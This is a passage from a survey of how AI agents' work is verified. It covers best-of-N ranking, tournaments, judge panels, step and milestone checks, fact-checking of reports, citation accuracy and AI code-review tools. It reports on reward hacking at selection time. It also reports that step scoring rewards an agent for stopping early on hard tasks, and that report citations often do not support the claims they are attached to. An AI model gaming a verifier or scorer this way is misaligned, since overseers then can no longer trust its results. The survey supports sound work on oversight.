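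More tests don't help much if they all contain the same mistake. In *Verification Trap* (2026), a verifier wrote tests based on a false premise and used them to choose among 64 programs. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 hardly changed how often it chose a wrong program when a right one was available.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same limit for models trained on their own accepted solutions. The weaker the model, the larger the share of those solutions that are wrong.

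### Ranking the attempts

A system doesn't have to submit the first attempt that passes. The table shows the main alternatives and when extra attempts lead towards the right answer instead of a lower limit on accuracy.

| Method | What the system submits | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | The first accepted attempt | The verifier accepts no wrong answers |
| Ranking | The attempt with the highest score | Only right answers get the very highest scores |
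| Pairwise comparison | The winner of a tournament | Right answers usually beat wrong ones, and errors don't repeat between matches |
| Majority vote | The most common answer | The right answer is more common than any single wrong one |
| Several judges | An attempt that most judges accept | Most judges reject every wrong answer |

Ranking, also known as best-of-N, favours attempts that the judge overrated, and a larger pool contains more of them. Suppose one attempt in ten is right, and right attempts score 0.8. Wrong attempts score 0.3, except for one in 200 that scores 0.95. The highest-scoring attempt is then right 62% of the time with 10 attempts, 84% with 30, 64% with 100 and 16% with 400. Generating attempts until one scores above 0.7, and accepting that one, would give a right answer 96% of the time.

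*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) compares choosing the highest-scored attempt to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. As selection gets stricter, true quality can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. Which of these will happen can't be predicted from a judge's average accuracy because, as *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out, selection takes place among the few highest scores.

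With real judges, ranking can do better or worse than accepting and rejecting. Iyengar tested Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers into one score. Choosing the answer with the highest score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for a system that used model judges to accept or reject. On GPQA's science questions, it gave about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% when a single judge gave one verdict per answer. On SWE-bench Verified, ranking an agent's patches beat every acceptance threshold tested when there were at least two attempts. With only one attempt, a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of solved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the system rejected some correct patches and had nothing to replace them with.

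Several methods make the choice depend less on a single score. Cobbe and colleagues got better results by taking a majority vote among the highest-ranked solutions. The vote worked best with the top 3 to 5 of 100 solutions, or about 30 of 3,200. Choosing at random, with higher-scored attempts more likely to be picked, helped only modestly with robot-control models in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that results kept improving with more attempts when the scoring was more pessimistic, but rose and then fell with ordinary ranking.

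### Comparing attempts in pairs

A judge that scores answers one at a time has nothing to compare them with, so its scores may be inconsistent. In *V1* (2026), models that compared their own solutions in pairs chose better among 16 attempts than models that scored each one separately with the same budget. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) runs a knockout tournament among eight attempts and decides each match by a vote on several aspects of the solutions. It reports better results with this method than with yes-or-no approval, a reward model or a majority vote.

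A knockout can exceed the limit that applies when a judge accepts or rejects attempts. Suppose 10% of attempts are right and a right attempt beats a wrong one 90% of the time, with independent errors. The winner is right 45% of the time with 8 attempts and 94% with 64, because the winner among 64 has survived six matches, each a new chance to eliminate a wrong answer. But if one in 200 wrong attempts beats every right one, about a quarter of pools of 64 contain such an attempt. A knockout also produces a winner when every attempt is wrong, so a system that must be able to give no answer has to check the winner separately.

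Judging every pair among 64 attempts takes 2,016 comparisons, while a knockout tournament takes 63. As a compromise, the judge in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) compares each attempt with only a few leading ones.

### Votes among attempts and judges

A majority vote among attempts needs no judge. A large vote will almost certainly pick the most common answer, so if 30% of attempts are right, the vote will be right when no wrong answer reaches 20% and wrong when one reaches 35%. Further attempts therefore soon stop helping, as Brown and colleagues found on MATH. A good verifier can still pick out a right answer that is too rare to win a vote, as *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) notes. Voting also works poorly for programs and essays, which rarely match exactly.

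When several judges vote on one attempt, shared errors make the panel less informative than its size suggests. If the average correlation between the errors of n judges is γ, *Odds Law* (2026) estimates that they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent judges. At a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand judges are worth only about ten. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten model judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies.

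A larger panel raises the limit only if it increases s/f. On MATH-500, Iyengar found that replacing one judge's verdict with the majority of nine raised the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, and the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.79, and accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, the majority accepted more right answers and a quarter fewer wrong ones, which raised accuracy by 1.2 points with 4 attempts and 4.8 points with 64.

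A developer can tell which case applies by testing the judges on a sample of attempts with known answers. Iyengar's planning method uses such a sample to choose the models, the number of attempts and the amount of checking. On new tasks, it came within 0.8 points of the best available choice, while every fixed rule tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. But the sample has to resemble later work. Iyengar's forecasts were badly off when a small sample came from older and weaker systems.

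## Checking every step or only the finished work

A judge that chooses among several attempts sees each one only after the author agent has finished it. A team can also check the work earlier, before the author builds on it. Suppose the shop from the discount example wants one program that calculates the discount, one that prints invoices with the discounted prices, and one that adds up the invoices in a monthly sales report. A *step-level check* examines each action or piece of reasoning, such as one edit or one command. A *milestone check* examines a part that can stand on its own, such as the discount program before the author starts on the invoices. An *end-of-task check* examines only the finished system.

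If the author wrongly gives the discount at exactly 100 euros, a milestone check can catch the error while it affects only one function. If nobody catches it until the end of the task, the invoices and the sales report are wrong too, and somebody has to trace the totals back to the discount. The benchmark *Multi-step SWE* (2026) uses milestone checks. A verifier tests the code after each stage, usually retesting behaviour from earlier stages as well, and the task counts as solved only if every stage passes.

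### How undetected errors compound

If each request has the same chance h of going wrong unnoticed, and the errors are independent, the probability that none of n requests in a row goes wrong unnoticed is (1 − h)^n.

| Chance that a request is silently wrong | 5 requests all right | 10 requests all right | 20 requests all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 4% | 82% | 66% | 44% |
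| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 6% | 73% | 54% | 29% |

When every request is checked, the effect of the checks on accuracy also compounds. In the worked example of a single review round, the reviewer catches 60% of errors but rejects 10% of correct work, and it lowers the author's accuracy from 95% to about 92%. Over twenty requests, the chance that all are handled correctly falls from 36% without review to 18% with it. If the author spoiled only 1.5% of the correct work it reopened, instead of half, that chance would be 48% with the same reviewer.

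### Twenty requests on the same code

Cuadron and Gupta measured this compounding on 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. An agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code produced for the previous request. Hidden tests graded the code after each request, but the agent never saw the results.

Ten models completed 51% of the chains of requests on average, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. A chain counted as complete if the final code passed every test, even if the agent had broken something and later repaired it. 39% of attempts had no failure at any point. At each request, a chain with no failures so far had a 3% to 6% chance of its first one, depending on the model, and this chance did not fall as the chain went on. Compounding Opus 5.5's rate over the whole chain predicts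 that 56.8% of its chains would have no failures, and 55.7% had none on the first attempt.

The models completed 66% to 84% of the individual requests. The paper's breakdown suggests that a request counted as incomplete as long as an earlier failure remained in the code. New failures appeared at only about 4% to 13% of requests, but only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed ever passed again. This would explain why the chain results don't fit a calculation that treats requests as independent, in which a model that completed 84% of requests would get through only 3% of chains.

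An undetected failure also made the next request harder. The table shows how often three models failed the next request's own tests, not counting failures they inherited. Each row compares the same requests on two versions of the code.

| Model | Failed on the developers' code | Failed on code with an undetected failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% | 8.7 points |
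| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% | 15.0 points |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% | 19.4 points |

The difference for Fable 5 could be chance. A simpler comparison with requests that followed verified work gave gaps of 18 points for Fable 5 and 24 for GPT-6 Astra, but about 9 points of each gap arose because requests that follow a failure tend to be harder.

Agent-written code that had passed the hidden tests was nearly as good a base for further work as code written by people. Across eleven models, the success rate on the next request was on average about one percentage point lower when agents built on their own verified code than when they built on the developers' code. This comparison leaves out 40 to 64 of the 140 projects, depending on the model, because the agents never got the code for them right.

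Agents often broke their own earlier work. In one chain, GPT-5.6 added three decorators, which are labels that attach extra behaviour to a function, to a library for command-line programs. Each one worked alone. The next request was to make all three work together on one function. Working in a new conversation, the agent saw in the project's history that the decorators were new, concluded that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve, and redesigned them. The test for the new request passed, but two tests for the previous request failed from then until the end of the chain. The change would have passed a milestone check that tested only the latest request.

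Faulty hidden tests caused some of the failures. A model that reran the doubtful cases attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests (17%) to tests that were stricter than the request or contradicted it. No person checked these labels, so the share is only a rough estimate.

### Telling the agent that something is wrong

Cuadron and Gupta then repeated the chains with one change. Whenever tests failed after a request, the agent received a message saying only that verification had failed, and it had one round to repair the code. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3 and was statistically clear for seven of the ten models.

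With repair rounds, the share of chains in which an agent broke a previously passing test also rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, although the increase was clear for only four models. Each repair started in a new conversation, so the agent first had to relearn how the code worked.

GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired more of their errors in the conversation where they had made them than in a new one, which is one reason to check soon after the work is done. When the message named the failing tests, GPT-5.6 repaired 46% of its errors in the original conversation and 28% in a new one. Kimi K3 repaired 47% and 33%. The comparison is approximate because the errors were not the same in both cases.

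Details in the message also helped. Within the original conversation, GPT-5.6 repaired 30% of its errors after one message without details. After three such messages it had repaired 44%, slightly less than after a single message that named the failed tests. But agents that knew which tests had failed changed more code. In new conversations, Opus 5.5 broke a previously passing test in 12% of rounds when it was given the names of the failed tests and in 7% when it wasn't.

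In one version of the experiment, the five models failed the next request 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair and 23% to 31% of the time after an unsuccessful one. Some of this gap may arise because errors that are easy to repair occur in easier parts of a project.

Cuadron and Gupta also rejected some correct submissions at random to measure the effect of false alarms. The table shows the share of 100 chains that each model completed in a single conversation.

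| Share of correct submissions rejected | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| No checks at all | 44% | 49% |
| 0% | 60% | 64% |
| 10% | 58% | 64% |
| 20% | 54% | 58% |
| 30% | 46% | 61% |
| 40% | 49% | 53% |
| 50% | 47% | 53% |

A false alarm led these agents to break correct work only 1.4% to 1.7% of the time. Ten false alarms in a chain would still have about a 14% chance of breaking it, and at the highest false-alarm rate, false alarms took up about a third of all model calls. False alarms did more harm when each repair started in a new conversation, where agents broke a passing test in 3.5% to 11.4% of cases. In that setup, rejecting half of the correct submissions erased the entire benefit of checking for Opus 5.5.

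These gains depend on hidden tests that a developer would not have. Models that reviewed code in the same study barely did better than chance, so using a reviewer agent instead of the tests would probably produce much smaller gains.

### Scoring steps in mathematics and in agents' work

Methods for having models check each step were developed mainly in mathematics. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, while an *outcome reward model* scores only the result. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained models with both kinds of feedback and found that feedback on steps worked significantly better on problems from the MATH dataset. The model trained with step feedback solved 78% of a representative sample of these problems. They also released 800,000 step labels from human annotators. ProcessBench, a later set of about 3,400 cases, tests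 whether a model can find the first wrong step in solutions to competition problems.

Checking every step suits mathematics because a reader can usually judge a step from the ones before it. If a solution concludes from 3x = 12 that x = 3, the step is wrong whatever follows. An agent's steps are harder to judge alone. A search that finds nothing may have been sensible, and an agent may reverse a bad edit two steps later. Whether opening a file was useful may depend on what the agent does with its contents. An agent can also make errors that cannot be reversed, such as emailing the wrong customer.

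*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labels each step a tool-using agent takes as correct, neutral or wrong. The neutral label covers reasonable exploration that leads nowhere. After an error, later steps that depend on it also count as wrong until the agent corrects it. Human experts labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs, and the study tested how well 20 models could reproduce those labels.

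The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on, matched 81.6% of the labels, but a checker that called every step correct would match roughly 63%. Gemini identified the first error, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of the runs. The models tended to approve too many steps and had the most trouble with neutral ones.

Scoring agents by their share of correct steps can also reward them for giving up. The smallest agent in the study, Qwen3-4B, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it stopped early on hard tasks instead of making more mistakes.

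Step scores were more useful when combined with a verdict on the whole run. Fan and colleagues had five models choose among eight attempts at each research question. Selecting first by predicted success and then by step quality raised accuracy by 1.9 to 15 percentage points over selecting by predicted success alone. The percentages fit a set of 53 questions, so the smallest gains probably amount to one extra correct answer.

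Other recent systems adapt step scoring to agents. *GUI-Shepherd* (2025) applies process reward models to agents that operate graphical interfaces. *SCI-PRM* (2026) scores each scientific reasoning step together with the tool call and the tool's output. It learned from labels produced by another automatic judge, so it may have inherited that judge's errors.

*Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) leaves a step out of the scoring when no check applies to it, so exploration costs the agent nothing. A step that fails an applicable check scores zero. During training, the reward for a run is

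w × outcome score + (1 − w) × process score

With a weight of w = 0.7 on the outcome and scores between 0 and 1, a failed run with perfect steps gets 0.3, and a successful run with a process score of 0.5 gets 0.85. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) keeps the process and outcome scores separate, because an agent can fail for reasons outside its control. For example, an agent that tries to book a table at a full restaurant may do everything right and still not get the user a table.

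### Verification failures in teams

When several agents work in sequence, each handoff is a natural point to check the work, but teams often fail to do so. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,600 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. They grouped these into faulty system design, misalignment between agents, and failures of task verification. The last group includes *no or incomplete verification*, in which agents skip a check or cover only part of the work, and *incorrect verification*, in which wrong work passes a check.

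*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline that produced a confident probability even though its later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. A check can also detect a problem but have no effect, a failure that *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists as "detection without consequence".

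*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) attributes 23.5% of failures to verification, including 8.2% to missing or incomplete checks and 9.1% to incorrect ones. It also reports incorrect verification in 66% of failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash and 14% of successful ones. The difference doesn't show that better checks would have prevented the failures, because in almost any run that ends with a wrong answer, some agent accepted that answer.

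An experiment that adds a check is better evidence. Meiklejohn (2026) reports in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* that Cemri and colleagues improved results by 15.6% when they added a check of the work against the task's overall objective. They used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so this gain and the frequency of each failure may not apply to current systems.

Checks can also introduce errors that compound. The multi-agent system in *Viva La Vida* (2026), which searched for mathematical proofs, saved its verifier's criticisms as memory for later attempts. Some of the criticisms were mistaken, so later attempts started from false information.

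### Deciding when to check

The main advantage of an end-of-task check is that a team runs it only once. Running fewer checks also produces fewer false alarms. The check can be brief, too. The verifier in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) first looks at the final screen and a summary of what the agent did, and gathers more evidence only if these leave the result unclear.

Checking at the end also leaves the author free to choose its method. For example, an author replacing an old discount function may delete it before writing the new one. Every test fails in between, even if the plan is sound. Only 6% to 14% of edits by the agents that Zhang and colleagues observed led to a recognised check before the next edit or the end of the run. On average, a separate critic at the end helped these agents more than reminders during the work, but the two approaches differed in who did the checking as well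 as when.

Early checks are worth their cost when an error would be expensive to undo or when the author will build a lot on the result. Let q be the chance that a piece of work is wrong, r the share of errors that the check catches, and L the extra cost of finding an error later. The check costs c, wrongly rejects a share f of correct work, and each false alarm costs a. Checking now pays if

q·r·L > c + (1 − q)·f·a

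Suppose 5% of the work is wrong, and a reviewer agent takes two minutes per check, catches 60% of errors and rejects 10% of correct work. Each false alarm wastes ten minutes. The check saves time on average if finding an error later would add more than about 98 minutes. For a test suite that takes 18 seconds, catches 90% of errors and rejects 1% of correct work, the threshold is about nine minutes. Once somebody has written good tests, it therefore makes sense to run them often. The rule might give these results for the shop.

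| Piece of work | Cost of undoing an error | What depends on it | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailing invoices to customers | High, since nobody can recall them | Customers' payments | Before sending |
| The discount function | Low at first, higher later | Invoices and sales report | Before starting on the invoices |
| A search for old discount rules in the code | None | Little, unless the author uses what it finds | When the author uses the result |
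| The layout of the sales report | Low | Nothing | At the end |

Even with early checks, the finished work still needs checking. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that components can each work as designed and still cause a failure together. The discount function might return the price after the discount, while the invoice program expects the full price and takes off 10% itself. Both would pass their own tests, but a customer with a 150-euro order would pay 121.50 euros instead of 135.

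## Checking reports and answers claim by claim

A checker usually splits a research report into single claims and compares each one with evidence, because a team can't test a report by running it, the way it can find the wrong price by running the discount and invoice programs together.

### From passage to verdict

Suppose an author agent writes this about an imaginary town: "Elmford made its buses free at weekends in 2023. Ridership rose 30% that year, a triumph for the council." According to the town's annual report, weekend ridership rose 30%, but total ridership fell 4% because the town cut weekday services to pay for the free weekend buses.

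| Stage | What the checker should do | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Split the passage | Separate the free weekends, the 30% rise and the triumph | It shortens the first claim to "Elmford made its buses free", which the weekday fares contradict |
| Restore context | Rewrite the second claim as "Total ridership on Elmford's buses rose 30% in 2023" | It leaves out the town and finds figures for another one |
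| Choose what to check | Set aside "a triumph" as an opinion | It also discards the 30%, which is in the same sentence |
| Find evidence | Retrieve the annual report | It retrieves a news article that repeats the error |
| Give a verdict | Accept the first claim and reject the second | It accepts the second because a page discusses Elmford's ridership in 2023 without giving this figure |
| Revise | Change "Ridership" to "Weekend ridership" | It deletes the whole sentence, including the part that was right |

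A checker can reach the wrong verdict on a claim that has lost its context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of a claim about a man's view of government regulations that no longer specifies which regulations. A checker may find that he takes the opposite view on regulating AI or healthcare and reject a correct claim. But adding context makes claims longer, and *Molecular Facts* (2024) warns that a checker can then reject a whole claim because of an error in a minor part.

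Some claims cannot be split. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) cites the claim that a 1968 championship victory solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker can confirm both the victory and the reputation without establishing that the victory solidified it.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated failures to find evidence from failures to use it. They tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 293 claims, first with small collections of passages chosen by human annotators. A single search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had decided, even though it had complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases the judge did not decide the claim, and in the other 18 a set of automatic rules overturned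 its verdict. When the system searched the full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and more elaborate search methods did not recover the loss.

### Truth, support and omission

Whether a claim is true and whether the cited source supports it are separate questions. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes a report that correctly put Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion but cited a web page that had never existed. A source that is wrong or out of date can also support a false claim, as happens if the author agent cites the mistaken news article about Elmford.

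A report can pass both tests and still mislead by omission. The corrected Elmford passage reads: "Elmford made its buses free at weekends in 2023. Weekend ridership rose 30% that year." Both sentences are true, and the annual report supports them. But a reader deciding whether to copy the policy also needs to know that the town cut weekday services and lost passengers overall. Checking claim by claim will not reveal the omission, because it covers only what the passage says.

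In three audits of AI-written clinical notes cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors. Model judges that compared such notes with the consultation transcript were close to chance at detecting missing content. The paper's hypothesis is that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model no text to check.

A checker can instead list the important facts in the sources and look for each one in the report. *Beyond Precision* (2026) uses this approach, weights the facts by importance, and finds that models are much better at making correct claims than at covering the important facts. The list will leave out any fact that the search misses.

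### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) was one of three early methods that turned claim checking into a score. It scores a text by the share of its claims that a chosen source supports. If Wikipedia supports 21 of a biography's 30 claims, the biography scores 70%. Human annotators gave ChatGPT's biographies an average score of 58.3%. When two annotators labelled the same text, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on which system wrote it.

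Min and colleagues also automated the scoring. The best automatic version for each system came within 2 points of the human score, but one version that was accurate for InstructGPT and ChatGPT was 9.9 points off for PerplexityAI. An accurate score doesn't guarantee accurate verdicts on individual claims, because false acceptances and false rejections can cancel out. These errors matter little for ranking models, but they matter for a repair agent, which acts on each verdict. FActScore also ignores omissions. One biography of Mary I of England scored well without explaining how she became queen.

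SAFE, published in 2024, replaced the fixed source with Google Search. It splits the text, rewrites vague claims, discards irrelevant ones and has a language model search for evidence. As *HalluLens* (2025) explains, its score, F1@K, also takes the length of the answer into account. It combines precision and recall as F1 does, with the share of claims that have support as the precision, P. The recall, R, depends on the number of supported claims, S:

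R = min(S/K, 1)

where K is the number of supported claims that counts as a complete answer. With 20 claims, 15 of them supported, and K = 25, P is 0.75, R is 0.6 and the score is 0.67. R measures quantity rather than importance, so 25 trivial facts earn full marks even if the text omits the main point.

VeriScore uses the same formula but extracts only claims that evidence could plausibly settle, and it reads the neighbouring sentences for context. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments. Three raters checked 50 claims against search results and all agreed on 82% of them. A small model trained to give the verdicts reached an F1 of 84.1% against human labels. Across 320 claims, the raters found that search results supported 55% and contradicted only 2.8%, so an "unsupported" verdict usually means that the results neither supported nor contradicted the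 claim.

Both methods do badly on research reports. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 621 claims from reports written by agents, with labels audited by experts. All the checkers in the table ran on GPT-4.1.

| Checker | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
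| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 |

The published proportions imply that calling every claim supported would be right about 59% of the time, more often than SAFE or VeriScore are. Both tend to reject a claim when no search snippet matches it, although the evidence may be spread across a whole document. GPT-Researcher accepted 98.9% of the supported claims but also roughly 70% of the unsupported ones, because it treats text on the same topic as support. DeepFact-Eval asks follow-up questions about details in each document. Checking a 200-claim report this way would cost about $232, or $42 if the claims are checked in groups of ten.

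The comparison may favour DeepFact-Eval, because the experts chose the final labels partly by auditing its verdicts. But they needed some help, since working alone in their own fields they judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of test claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after they had audited three agents in turn.

### Citations in reports written by agents

Measurements of how often cited sources support the claims vary widely. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found citation accuracy between 40% and 80% across systems. The benchmark *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) gave higher figures, with 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). The tasks and the rules for judging support differ, so the figures are not directly comparable.

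*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models. For the frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A reader who checks only that a link opens and the page is on topic would miss most of these failures. As the limit on search tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

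Onweller and colleagues suggest that models confuse facts when they combine many passages. Their measurement may exaggerate the problem, because their program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the writer had not meant it to cover. A model also judged whether the sources supported the sentences, and the researchers calibrated it on only 50 to 100 verdicts.

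Human reviewers found that claims were better supported in *DealsFlow* (2026), a system that writes reports on start-ups for venture capital investors. Of 240 cited claims, 84.2% had full support. But 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction, and the reviewers found nine important issues missing from the reports.

In a team of agents, errors can enter whenever one agent summarises another's work. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through Nvidia's AI-Q, in which searchers summarise web pages, researchers write notes and an orchestrator writes the report. Mistakes appeared in 3.8% of snippets taken from a single page, 62% of sentences in summaries of several pages and 70.8% of sentences in the researchers' notes. Many of these mistakes never reached the report. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final text, mostly by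 mishandling citations. Telling it to avoid uncited information and giving it source snippets instead of notes raised the share of claims with adequate citations by 5%.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by nine research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. A program that only checks whether a value appears in the agent's files accepts almost all of them.

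### Agents that repair reports

A fact-checking agent can find many errors before a report reaches its reader. In *KAPPA* (2026), a team of agents that checks proofs in statistics papers, a separate fact-checker found 14 to 23 problems in each of six draft reports. Most were small, such as wrong line numbers, but some drafts credited evidence to the wrong agent or included corrections that no reviewer had proposed.

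Repair can also remove supported information. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three ways of handling unsupported claims in 916 answers that a detector had flagged. One answer stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source supported only the possible prison term. Deleting the claim removed the prison term along with the arrest date, while replacing the claim with source text or rewriting it kept the prison term.

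A Llama judge flagged unsupported content in 91.4% of the original answers. This fell to 65.3% with deletion, 69.1% with replacement and 70.5% with rewriting. Deletion kept 64.3% of the text, compared with 80.1% for rewriting. A Gemma judge ranked the methods in the same order but still flagged unsupported content in at least 95% of the answers whichever repair was used, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

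The verifier behind these repairs caught 86% of the unsupported claims, but only 40% of the claims it flagged and sent for repair were unsupported. The detector also flagged 176 answers that human annotators considered clean, and the system edited 83.5% of them.

Revision can damage citations too. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), 68% of Sonar Deep Research's reports had no citations left after the system reflected on its own work. A team should therefore check the revised report as well as the draft.

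Some claims that a verifier accepts are still wrong. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 accepted claims and found five wrong. All five were small inaccuracies, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Claims that a second model disputed were wrong 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% for randomly chosen ones, so disputed claims are good candidates for human review.

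Checking can cost far more than writing. *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimates that an article written by a cheap model costs about 0.1 cents to generate and over 20 cents to fact-check. Web searches account for roughly two-thirds of the average cost of checking.

### New evidence and shared sources

Retrieved evidence can contradict both the author and the checker's own expectations, which rereading cannot do. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a Qwen model made 33 unsupported final claims in 512 trials. It corrected all 33 when given evidence against them and none when given a response that contained no information.

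How independent this makes the checker depends on where it looks for evidence. If it opens only the cited page, it can detect a misquotation but not an error in the page itself. The agent in *DeepResearchEval* (2026) therefore searches for evidence beyond the report's citations. This doesn't help if the search returns the same misinformation as the cited page. The repair agent in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) has this problem because it must check a report using the same search environment as the report's author, including the misleading material added to it.

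Several web pages can also repeat a single source. Suppose Elmford's council issued a press release that left out the word "weekend", and three newspapers copied it. The author cites one newspaper, and the checker finds the other two and counts them as independent confirmation. To find the error, the checker would have to trace the figure back to the press release and compare the release with the annual report. This extra work would not raise a citation score. Ding and colleagues found no benchmark that examines the claim, the citation, the supporting passage and the reliability of the source together.

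## AI code-review tools in professional use

Many software teams now have a reviewer agent comment on pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other developers examine before merging. Public projects record these comments and what happened next, so researchers can study far more reviews than an experiment could produce. But developers can ignore correct comments or follow wrong ones, so their reactions don't reliably show whether a comment was correct.

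### From pull request to comments

A review tool starts from the *diff*, the list of lines that a pull request adds and removes, and gathers other code that the change may affect. One or more agents then look for problems. The tool drops doubtful findings, merges duplicates, ranks the rest by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines. *Code Review*, Anthropic's documentation for a service launched in March 2026, and *OpenCodeReview*, an August 2026 paper on an open-source Alibaba tool, describe quite different versions of this process.

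| Step | Anthropic's Code Review | Alibaba's OpenCodeReview |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the work | Several agents examine the change in parallel, each looking for a different kind of problem | Fixed rules select the files and a checklist for each, and one agent reviews each file |
| Gather context | The agents can use the full codebase | Each agent has six tools with limited output, such as a search that returns at most 100 matches |
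| Filter findings | A verification step checks them against how the code behaves | The same model, now shown only the diff, deletes comments that the diff contradicts |
| Post comments | The service merges duplicates, ranks findings by severity and comments on the lines | The tool matches the code quoted in each comment to a line number |

OpenCodeReview's filter and Anthropic's verification step would handle some incorrect comments differently. Suppose a pull request makes a shop's discount function return the reduced price, and an agent comments that the invoice program, in another file, will now subtract the discount twice. OpenCodeReview's filter doesn't have access to the invoice program, so it keeps the comment whether it is right or wrong. Anthropic's verification step could check the invoice program and drop the comment if it is wrong, but this takes more computation.

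OpenCodeReview's rules always select the same files and checklists for a given pull request. However, the tool skips any file whose diff would fill more than 80% of the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), which leaves those changes unreviewed.

On a benchmark of 200 pull requests, OpenCodeReview with Claude Opus 4.6 made 889 comments. About 34% of them matched a list of problems that engineers had verified, and they covered 20% of the list. Claude Code's local review command, running the same model, covered 29% of the list but made 5,980 comments, about 30 per pull request, and only 7% of them matched. It also used almost 15 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process. With the newer Claude Opus 4.8, the tools were closer in F1, a score that combines the share of comments that matched with the share of the list covered. OpenCodeReview scored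 17.9% and Claude Code scored 14.1%.

The comparison does not cover Anthropic's hosted service, which works differently from the local command. The benchmark shares authors with OpenCodeReview, and it counts a useful comment as wrong if the comment is not on the list. Nobody tested the tool without its filter, so the filter's contribution is unclear.

Anthropic says a hosted review costs $15 to $25 and takes 20 minutes on average. The reviews in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* cost less than ten cents each, presumably because the models did much less searching and checking. A team that has the service review every new version of a pull request pays for each review. Teams can give the agents written instructions, such as to post at most five minor comments or to cite a line of code for any claim about behaviour.

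The service never approves or blocks a pull request, even when it finds a serious bug or the review fails. A team that wants serious findings to block a merge has to write its own program to read the results.

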